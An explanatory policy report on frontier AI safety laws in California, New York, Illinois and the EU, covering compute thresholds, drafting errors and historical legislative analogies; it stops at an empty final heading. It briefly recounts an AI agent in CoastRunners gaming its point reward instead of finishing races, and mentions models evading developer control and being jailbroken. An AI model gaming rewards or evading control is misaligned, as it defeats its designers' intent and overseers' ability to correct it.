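# Unintended effects of frontier AI bills, and whether better drafting prevents them

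## What frontier AI bills require and whom they are meant to reach

A frontier AI bill is a bill or law that places safety duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. These measures are mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a major cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. Other laws cover most everyday harms, such as those caused by biased hiring software. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains comparable rules. Congress had not settled on a federal standard when New York's governor signed that state's law, which left New York and California setting de facto rules for the whole country, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

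### What the laws regulate

The state laws start with the concept of a foundation model. California's SB 53, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. In everyday use, a frontier model is one of the most advanced foundation models of its day. A statute needs something measurable, so SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

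That number measures training compute, the total operations a developer's machines perform to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its output, so a bigger model or more data takes more arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that rule, a model with a trillion weights crosses 10^26 after about 17 trillion tokens. A computing cluster running continuously at 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in between eleven and twelve days.

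Training compute is an easily measured proxy for the danger legislators care about. The argument for using it is that AI has improved mostly through scaling, so frontier models generally take the most compute to train, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains. The analysis also cites a projection that some models would use roughly 100 times more training compute in 2026 than in 2023. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a different part of the industry each year.

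After a model is trained, a developer or a customer can fine-tune it. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of an earlier California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a trained model by exposing it to additional data. For example, a software company might fine-tune a general model on medical records, which would take far less computing than the original training.

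Who can do this depends on who holds the weights. Some developers publish them, and anyone can then download, run and alter the model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. The committee's staff said that outside experts can examine open-source tools, but that people with bad intentions can also modify them more easily than closed-source ones. Legislators face a further difficulty because a developer cannot recall weights it has published and has little control over the derivative models (copies and modified versions) that other people make.

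### How a bill becomes law

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California Senate on 7 February 2024, and the Senate passed it on 21 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill then went to the other chamber, the Assembly. In each chamber, committees hold hearings, their staff publish an analysis, and members can ask for changes before they vote. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

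Newsom then convened a working group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53, also by Wiener. By the time the Assembly committee considered the bill for a second time, on 11 September 2025, amendments had removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The latest amendments were less than a week old, and staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

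In New York, the governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will later enact agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December. She signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it, so commentary on the 2025 bill often describes rules that will never apply.

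### The texts compared

The California, New York and Illinois laws now share most of their wording. *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, found the scope and core requirements of the California and New York laws largely identical. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known before its passage as SB 315, follows the same pattern.

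All three put the heaviest duties on the large frontier developer, a company that has trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The laws limit that risk to single incidents in which a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

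Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties. They must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone.

The New York entry in the table comes from the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the New York State Assembly's print of the chapter amendment. The SB 1047 entry describes the bill as of June 2024, before its last amendments.

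| Text | Date and status | Covered parties | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost; those who fine-tune such models on a very large scale; operators of large computing clusters | Safety protocol and shutdown capability before training; no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm; audits; incident reports within 72 hours | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor; 30% for later violations | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection |
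| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers (above 10^26 operations); more duties above $500 million revenue | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | AGORA; Future of Privacy Forum |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; effective January 2027 | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research exempt | Safety framework; transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours; ownership disclosure | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | New York State Assembly |
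| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; effective January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus annual independent audits and whistleblower protection | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | Illinois General Assembly |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2024; these rules apply since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; more duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; for systemic risk, also evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |

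The bills differ more in their penalties than in their duties. Under the June 2024 text of SB 1047, a developer could have been fined $10 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $100 million to develop, excluding labor. The state laws allow a fine of $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue and far less for the biggest companies. The main penalty clauses in New York and Illinois apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers there must report incidents, but those clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

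### What the authors wanted

Whether a bill's effect is unintended depends on what legislators meant the bill to do, so their stated purposes matter. Those purposes differ more than the bills' shared wording suggests.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an early official summary of the bill, describes safeguards that developers and suppliers of computing power would adopt "to prevent critical harms". Wiener's own statement added a second aim of helping start-ups and researchers through a public computing cluster.

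SB 53 is mostly about information. Its findings call for legislation to track the frontier and alert policymakers and the public to serious risks, "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The legislature found that the leading companies already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that reporting across the industry was too uneven to protect the public. It also acknowledged that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may be needed then. The gap in the bill's coverage of smaller companies was therefore deliberate.

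Whether a bill aims to prevent harm or to provide information affects how one judges its results. Suppose a developer publishes an honest framework, follows it, discloses a serious remaining risk and releases the model anyway, and a disaster follows. SB 53 would have produced the transparency called for in its findings, but the same events would have defeated the purpose of SB 1047. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that lawmakers should begin by mandating transparency, because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

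The stated purpose of New York's law changed between the original bill and the amended version. The original bill's sponsors wanted safety reports "in order to limit critical harm", as quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025). The amended findings, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), refer to creating more transparency and follow California's nearly word for word, including a mention of wildfire forecasting. However, six of California's sixteen findings have no counterpart in New York's, including the one about sparing smaller companies and the one about the risks those companies may pose later. Without them, it is harder to judge whether the New York law reaches too far or not far enough. Hochul's signing statement, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, helps a little, since she referred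 to "holding the biggest developers accountable" and a "unified benchmark" with California.

The Illinois act contains no findings, so its purpose has to be inferred from its sponsors' statements. Senator Mary Edly-Allen said the law would put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats. The law itself works mainly through disclosure and audits. Illinois lawmakers modeled the bill on the New York and California laws in the hope of furthering a national standard, according to CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers*. They also seem to have copied at least one drafting mistake. Both the New York and Illinois texts penalize anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without filing a disclosure statement, but neither defines the term.

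The EU's AI Act has the broadest aims. Article 1 lists a well-functioning internal market, the uptake of trustworthy AI, the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. With so many goals, almost any effect the rules have on model developers will advance one goal and hinder another.

### What counts as an unintended side effect

An unintended side effect of these laws is a result of their wording that does not serve their stated purpose. Sometimes a law covers the wrong party, and lawyers then call it overinclusive. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 left the original developer responsible for a model after someone else had fine-tuned it, as long as the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations. That is nearly a third of the compute that brought a new model under the bill. The Assembly committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a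 model's safety after another company had altered it that much.

A law can also be underinclusive, meaning that it misses a party it has reason to cover. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its models with less compute than SB 53's threshold. Yet tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found those models far more vulnerable than comparable American ones to hijacking and to jailbreaking, in which a user's prompts get around the safety training. A model with weak safeguards is catastrophic only if it is also capable of something terrible. Still, the Assembly committee included DeepSeek's R1 in its examples of frontier models, so California's legislators had such systems in mind.

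Bad incentives are harder to spot, because a law may reach the right company and still reward the wrong behavior. SB 53 lets developers set the standards in their own safety frameworks and then, as Singer and Phillips-Robins explain, requires them to follow what they wrote. New York's law takes the same approach, and a company that fails to comply with its own framework can be fined. A company that promises demanding tests therefore takes on more legal risk than one that promises vague ones. Publication discourages weak frameworks, since customers, journalists and rivals can read them, and a company that makes a material change must publish its reasons within 30 days. Which incentive is stronger will depend on how closely people read what companies publish.

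## How a law's wording comes to miss its purpose

Legislators had trouble writing rules for new technology long before frontier AI. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, collects earlier examples and explains in general terms what went wrong. The term "misspecification" comes from AI safety research, where it describes a system that behaves differently from what its designers wanted. In 2016, for example, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. They wanted the agent to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to set up. The agent learned to drive in tight circles, collecting the same power-ups and crashing into other boats, and never finished the course.

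### Purpose, text and effect

The article applies the same idea to law by separating a rule's purpose, text and effect. The purpose is the result legislators want. The text is what they enact, and it often relies on a proxy because nobody can measure the purpose directly. The effect depends on how companies, regulators and courts interpret the text and how officials enforce it. Governance misspecification occurs when the effect fails to serve the purpose because the proxy is a poor match for it.

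Compute thresholds use compute as a proxy for a model's capability, and capability as a proxy for risk, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that technical measures of this kind are often poor proxies for harm.

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the classic example, the rule "no vehicles in the park". Suppose the city's only aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes. The rule is then overinclusive, because it also bans electric cars. If the city instead wants to keep out loud music, the rule is underinclusive, because anyone can carry in a speaker. Which way a rule errs therefore depends on its purpose as well as its wording. A rule can also err in both directions. If the city wants to protect pedestrians, the rule bans a parked ice-cream van but allows a galloping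 horse.

Hart used the example to make a point about ambiguity. A car is plainly a vehicle, but people can argue about whether bicycles and toy cars are. A longer definition would settle those arguments, but even a perfectly clear rule can apply to the wrong cases. In 1991, Frederick Schauer, another legal philosopher, gave the example of a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. An instruction to "drive safely" would match the purpose exactly, but drivers would disagree about what it required and police would enforce it unevenly. The speed limit is wrong in some cases, but everyone can follow it.

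A law can cover a few harmless cases or miss a few harmful ones without being badly written. To prove bad drafting, critics also need to show that another workable text would have led to fewer or less serious mistakes.

Some laws don't use a proxy. Section 1 of the Sherman Antitrust Act declares contracts and combinations in restraint of trade illegal, and the article describes it as a success. But courts have to work out the details case by case, which does little to help a company decide whether it can release a product next month.

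### Drafting errors

A law's effect can differ from its purpose for at least four reasons. Legislators may choose the wrong words, technology may change, the people under the law may adapt to its text, or legislators may accept a gap between effect and purpose to reach agreement. Better wording seems able to fully fix only the first problem, and the historical cases mostly support that claim.

Nevada enacted the first American law on driverless cars in June 2011. The official digest in the Nevada Legislature's *Nevada Autonomous Vehicle Legislation* describes an autonomous vehicle as one that uses "artificial intelligence, sensors and global positioning system coordinates to drive itself" without a person's active intervention. Commentators soon pointed out that many new cars could already brake or steer for a moment without the driver. Read literally, the definition arguably covered these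 cars, though a manufacturer could have replied that an emergency brake doesn't need GPS coordinates. If the definition did cover them, their drivers would need a special license endorsement, and dealers could not sell the cars without a safety certificate.

The definition took effect on 1 March 2012, according to the Nevada Legislature's *AB511* (2011). The Nevada Department of Motor Vehicles' *Adopted Regulation R084-11* (2012) came into force the same day and excluded crash avoidance, adaptive cruise control, parking assistance and similar systems. So by the time the definition applied to anyone, the department had dealt with the danger that it would effectively ban most new cars. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* says instead that the legislature had to repeal its law to avoid such a ban.

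The legislature then replaced the definition in the statute, and the Nevada Legislature's *SB313* (2013) records the governor's approval in June 2013. The new definition, printed in the Nevada Legislature's *2014 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2014), excludes a list of driver-assistance systems "unless any such system, alone or in combination with any other system" allows the car to drive without human control or monitoring. This released the cars that legislators had never meant to cover, while the "unless" condition prevented a manufacturer from escaping the law by selling a self-driving car as a bundle of assistance features. Legislators amended the definition again in 2017, and the Nevada Legislature's *NRS 482A.030* (2020) relies on the automation levels in an engineering standard.

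The New York and Illinois laws use the term "large frontier model" without defining it. This is the same kind of error, and adding one definition would fix it.

One provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress passed in 1984, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Read literally, the provision covers anyone who breaks a website's terms of service or looks at social media at work against company policy. Prosecutors charged several people on theories like these. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, nobody who drafted, promoted or voted for the law wanted to criminalize so much.

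Congress amended the act several times, but it was the courts that narrowed the key phrases. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, warned that "ubiquitous, seldom-prosecuted crimes invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". More precise wording could have prevented this problem, but legislators would first have had to decide which misuse they wanted to punish. The article suggests that they had only a vague idea, roughly "doing bad things with a computer". Better wording can fix a drafting error only if the drafters know what they want, and legislators must still pass the amendment.

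### Technological change

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of supercomputers that other countries might use to design missiles or nuclear weapons. The rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and the limit in 1991 was 195. The Clinton administration raised it to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996, 12,300 in 1999, then 20,000 and 28,000 in 2000, and finally 85,000, more than 400 times the 1991 limit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* dates the last increase to 2000, but according to *High Performance Computer Export*, President Clinton did not report it to Congress until 19 January 2001.

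Ordinary commercial computers kept exceeding the limit, and foreign companies sold them too, so the rule reduced American firms' sales without keeping the machines from anyone. Raising the limit eased this problem by exempting more ordinary computers, but it did not address clustering, in which a buyer links many ordinary computers so that they work as one. By the late 1990s, a cluster of uncontrolled machines could outperform most supercomputers.

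The United States once restricted computer exports by speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, called this system ineffective in *Export Controls* (2000) because it controlled individual machines and could not stop a country from linking the ones it was free to buy. A follow-up, GAO's *Export Controls* (2001), found the January 2001 increase in the threshold inadequately justified. A year later President Bush announced a further increase to 190,000 MTOPS, and GAO again found that the supporting report left key issues unaddressed. The government did not abandon MTOPS until 2006.

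No numerical limit would have solved this. A lower one would have covered office computers, and a higher one would have let buyers build clusters from more powerful parts. Adding the word "cluster" to the definition would not have worked either, because buyers could link the machines after delivery. An effective rule would have had to control the ordinary machines.

Wording affects how well a law ages, as the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 shows. The act prohibits distributing any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" designed primarily to decrypt copyrighted material. Representative Howard Coble, who helped write it, said the drafters had aimed at "black boxes", physical devices with almost no use except piracy. Those devices never became common, because pirates used free software instead. Courts applied the act to the software, and even to links to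 websites that offered it. Defendants argued that computer code was protected speech, but courts upheld the act.

The article classifies the act as overinclusive, since Congress banned more than it had meant to. One could also call the act a success, because a legislator who wanted to stop people from breaking copy protection would be glad that the text covered "technology" and not just physical devices. That broad wording let the law cover new methods of piracy, but it also extended the law to speech that nobody in Congress had considered.

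### Strategic responses

In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned to use a loophole. Its Fractional Orbital Bombardment System would send a missile along an orbital path and bring it down before it had completed a full circuit. The system complied with the treaty if an object is in orbit only after going all the way around. It also let missiles avoid American early-warning radar. The United States eventually improved its radar, and in 1979, twelve years after the treaty, the Soviets agreed to close the loophole with a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

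Governments can act faster against companies. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia altered its A100 and H100 chips to comply and sold the new versions, the A800 and H800, to Chinese customers. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned a chip around her department's cut-off, "I'm going to control it the very next day". But the rule that covered the redesigned chips came a year after the original. It took effect within a week of its announcement because the department waived the usual 30-day waiting period.

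The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that people who know how they will be assessed start working toward the measure and lose sight of its purpose. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* illustrates the point with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. The remedy for cheating like Volkswagen's is better detection and punishment, but Nvidia followed the rule as written, so the government could stop its sales only by changing the rule.

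New wording can therefore stop one way of avoiding a law, sometimes completely, but it cannot end avoidance, because those the law regulates can look for ways around each new version.

### Deliberate compromise

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 settled a long dispute between record companies and the makers of recording equipment. It let consumers copy music for private use, and in return, companies selling digital recorders had to pay royalties and install a system that prevented people from making copies of copies. Congress expected digital audio tape to become a household standard, but it never did. In 1998 the record companies tried to stop Diamond Multimedia from selling the Rio, a portable MP3 player.

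The outcome depended on a chain of definitions, as Judge O'Scannlain (1999) explained in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*. To count as a "digital audio recording device", a machine had to be able to copy a "digital musical recording". The act defined that term as an object containing only sounds and material incidental to them, and expressly excluded any object that contained computer programs. Hard drives contain programs, and the Rio copied music only from hard drives, so the act did not apply to it.

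The trial judge had warned that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" the act, because any manufacturer could avoid it by passing music through a computer. O'Scannlain accepted that this might be true but wrote that the act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole".

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* attributes the exclusion of computers from the law to a lack of foresight, since Congress expected people to record on tape. A footnote in the court's opinion suggests another explanation. Diamond asserted that the exclusion was part of a negotiated bargain, without which the computer industry would have fought the bill. Diamond had an interest in saying so, but it produced an affidavit from a participant in the negotiations. The Senate committee's report also stated that a typical personal computer would fall outside the act.

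If Diamond was right, the exclusion was deliberate. A broader definition would have covered the Rio, but it might also have kept the act from passing. It would also have helped the record companies less than they hoped. They would have gained royalties, but the copying would have continued because MP3 files generally carried no copyright codes for the copy-control system to detect. Most likely, the compromise created a gap that seemed small in 1992, and MP3 files then made it enormous.

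Compromises of this kind are common because a bill's supporters often want different things. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that conflicts among a proposal's goals become more visible as the proposal becomes more concrete. They also caution that an imperfect design may reflect an effort to pass something useful under political constraints. California's decision to spare smaller developers the full duties of SB 53 is an example. An amendment extending those duties to smaller developers would be a new policy choice rather than a drafting fix.

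### Whose purpose counts

Legislators may vote for the same bill for different reasons, although the discussion so far has treated a legislature as having one purpose. Thirty-six members of Nevada's Assembly and twenty of its senators voted for the driverless-car bill, which also gave owners of electric and alternative-fuel vehicles parking privileges and access to carpool lanes. Some members may have cared mainly about parking. The Senate amended and passed the bill on 6 June 2011, four days after receiving it, and the Assembly accepted the changes the same day. The 56 supporters are unlikely to have all shared a view on emergency brakes.

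Textualists, who hold that judges should apply the enacted words as an ordinary reader would understand them, distrust appeals to intent because the words are the only thing the whole legislature approved. Purposivists, who read a law in light of its aims, reply that legislators choose words for a reason, and that a judge who ignores the reason will apply rules where they do no good. The disagreement matters most when courts apply old rules to new technology, because the legislators will not have thought about the case.

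The Rio decision illustrates how much weight different records carry. O'Scannlain held that a court does not need legislative history where the text is clear, but he reviewed the committee reports anyway. The record companies cited a House report that described the exclusion as one for computer programs, and argued that it did not extend to hard drives. The judge answered that the text excluded the objects in which programs were stored. He needed a Senate report to interpret only one ambiguous phrase, about copying music from a transmission such as a radio broadcast. He mentioned the negotiator's affidavit only in the footnote.

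People can cite the same document as evidence of different purposes for a law. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* cites a Senate report to show that Congress wanted to prevent serial copying. In the Rio decision, Judge O'Scannlain quoted the same report to show that the act's purpose was to protect consumers' right to record music for private use. The decision defeated the law if its aim was to prevent serial copying, but O'Scannlain took personal use as the main purpose and found the player entirely consistent with it.

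Findings and purpose clauses in the enacted text are the strongest evidence of a law's purpose, because the legislature voted on them. Committee reports and analyses usually come next, followed by what sponsors said before the vote. Testimony by outsiders is weaker because it shows what legislators heard, but not why they voted as they did. For example, the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013) record that a lobbyist for car manufacturers told senators their new bill excluded driver assistance. Accounts that participants give after a dispute has begun are the most suspect.

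Drafters can reduce the uncertainty by adding a purpose clause, as *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends. They can also instruct courts to read every other provision to serve that purpose. Even a strict textualist would have to follow that instruction, since it is part of the text. Lawyers disagree about whether judges should have this much discretion. The article favors it for AI, where rules may need to adapt quickly, but concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work.

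A judge can use a purpose clause to resolve a doubtful phrase, but will be reluctant to use it to override a clear exclusion like the one for computers in the 1992 act. If the clause lists several aims, the judge also has to rank them, which is likely to be a problem with the EU's AI Act. Illinois's statute has no findings, so a court interpreting an ambiguous phrase would have to rely on weaker records of the law's purpose.

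### Judging a drafting fix

The history suggests three questions to ask about any amendment that its supporters describe as a fix:

1. What purpose is on record, and in which document?
2. Which cases does the old text catch, and which does the new text catch?
3. Did total error fall, or did the drafters trade one kind of error for the other?

Requiring a recorded purpose stops critics from judging a law against the purpose they would have preferred. Where the records conflict, as they did over home taping, an honest critic judges the amendment against each purpose and reports both results. The cases compared should involve real companies and products where possible, since Nevada's mistake became obvious once people considered cars already on sale.

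Total error depends on how serious the mistakes are as well as how many there are. Suppose a state raises a speed limit from 55 to 65, which lets 90 safe drivers and 10 dangerous ones go faster. The new limit makes fewer mistakes, but someone who thinks that one fatal crash outweighs a great many slow journeys could still reject it. The imbalance can be larger in frontier AI laws, where a needless report may take a few days of staff time and a missed danger may kill people. Overinclusion still does harm, because a law that catches too many people can lose the support of the courts and the public, as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act showed.

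Nevada's 2013 definition does well on all three questions. Its text and the committee minutes show the same aim, it removed ordinary cars from the law's scope, and its final condition kept self-driving cars covered. The increases in the supercomputer limit do less well. They lifted controls on commercial machines that the government had little reason to restrict, but they did not address clusters and made more powerful components available to anyone who wanted to build a cluster.

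Amendments to California's SB 1047 traded one drafting risk for another. The version that the Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and also any model likely to perform as well as one trained at that level in 2024. The final version dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the performance test helped avoid missing capable models trained with little compute, while the cost requirement helped avoid covering cheap models trained with a lot of it. Whether the change was an improvement depends on how dangerous cheap models become, which legislators could not have known in 2024.

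## Choosing the threshold that decides who is covered

Drafters can base a threshold on the model's training compute, training cost or tested capabilities, or on the company's revenue or research spending. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom's working group wrote after the SB 1047 veto, describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what ought to attract scrutiny and what someone can measure.

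According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text of SB 53 directed the Attorney General to favor tests that were simple, that a developer could apply before training, and that outsiders could verify. A good threshold should also track danger reasonably closely and be hard to avoid, but no candidate does well on all five criteria.

| Measure | What it tracks | When the developer knows it | Who can verify it | How a developer could avoid it |
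|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Capability, and more loosely risk | Before training, as an estimate | Cloud providers that rent out the chips | Train more efficiently, reuse existing models, or use more compute when the model answers |
| Training cost | The developer's resources | Before training, at current prices | Anyone with the chip-hours and a market price | Wait for cheaper chips, or leave some costs out |
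| Company revenue | Ability to pay for compliance | After the financial year ends | Auditors and tax authorities | Delay sales |
| R&D spending | The scale of a company's AI work | When it sets its budget | Auditors with access to its accounts | Record research under another heading |
| Tested capability | What the model can do | After training | Evaluators with access to the model | Test less, or choose easier tests |

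### How well each measure works

The case for a compute threshold rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable, and that more capable models can do more harm. A developer can estimate compute in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run. For example, an Nvidia A100 running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations a second would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it could check the developer's figure without learning how the model works.

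In practice, the rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Outsiders have to make rough estimates. The research group Epoch AI has a method of inferring training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested the method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. Epoch AI also listed 22 models that probably used less than 10^25 operations but might have used more.

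Legislators must also decide what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to its compute and developers do it repeatedly. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California and New York also count fine-tuning and other modifications. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project uses, with a few exceptions such as work done only to reduce societal risks. Otherwise, developers could leave large parts of their work out of the count.

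Some cases are difficult under any of these approaches. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) ask whether to count the compute that generates synthetic training data, and whether to count work twice when a run fails and restarts from a saved copy. They cite industry estimates that the later stages of training now take 10 to 20% of total training compute. For models near the threshold, these choices decide who is covered. A model that used 9.5 × 10^25 operations in its main run would cross 10^26 if fine-tuning added another 10%.

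A cost test starts from the same count of chip-hours, so it has all these problems and also requires a price for each chip-hour. Revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, but accountants already measure it. R&D spending is closer to the activity legislators care about, but it is harder for outsiders to see. Epoch AI was able to study the research computing budgets of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both had published them to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

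*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a threshold based on a model's capabilities would keep working as training became more efficient. But nobody can test a model before it exists, and benchmarks measure general ability poorly. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that such a threshold would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the law.

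### Two worked examples

Consider a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training data. The rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is a close real example, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25. EU law presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, though the developer can try to rebut the presumption, while California law does not count it as a frontier model.

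Many newer models use only some of their weights for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights but uses 49 billion at a time, according to Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*. The rule of thumb counts only the weights in use, so a model with this design would need about 340 trillion tokens of training data to cross 10^26, more than 20 times the amount in the example above. A model that used all 1.6 trillion weights for each token would cross it after about 10 trillion. Willison still described DeepSeek-V4-Pro as "almost on the frontier".

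The second calculation converts compute into money. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the training run costs about $139 million, which is above a $100 million threshold. If the price falls below about $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than $100 million and the model would not be covered. A law with this threshold could therefore cover only the earlier of two identical models trained a year apart.

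### SB 1047's performance and cost tests

According to a footnote in the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the drafters had accidentally left the words "in 2024" in the definition of a covered model during earlier amendments, and Wiener had agreed to remove them. The text that the Senate passed in May still contained those words in its performance test, which compared a model with one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". But the footnote refers to the first paragraph of the definition, and the performance test was in the second paragraph of the May text, so the drafters may have wanted the words there.

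With those two words, the standard stays at the 2024 level, and models that are cheaper to train meet it each year as methods improve. Without them, a natural reading is that the standard rises over time, because a developer would compare its model with whatever 10^26 operations can currently produce. A fixed standard suits a bill meant to prevent critical harms, since a model that could help build a weapon in 2024 does not become harmless when its rivals improve. However, it would also cover more and more ordinary models.

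The fixed standard was also hard to apply in practice. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations. A developer applying the test in 2024 would have had to compare its planned model with one that nobody had announced.

In the final version of the bill, a $100 million cost test replaced the performance test. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this addressed a common criticism that the bill would cover far more than frontier models as computing became cheaper. The cost test would have exempted no one at first, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. Developers had to use the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, so a general fall in prices would have helped them avoid coverage, but a private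 discount would not.

Evidence since 2024 suggests that the bill's final text was worse at preventing harm than the May text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would almost certainly have met the May performance test, but it would probably have fallen below the final compute threshold. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that the best downloadable model on its index of cyber capabilities, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had reached the level of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. The May text would have covered such models, along with many that pose no serious danger. The final text was easier to apply and less burdensome for start-ups, which was one of Wiener's stated aims, but to achieve that aim the drafters gave up much of the bill's protection against efficient models.

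### From compute to revenue

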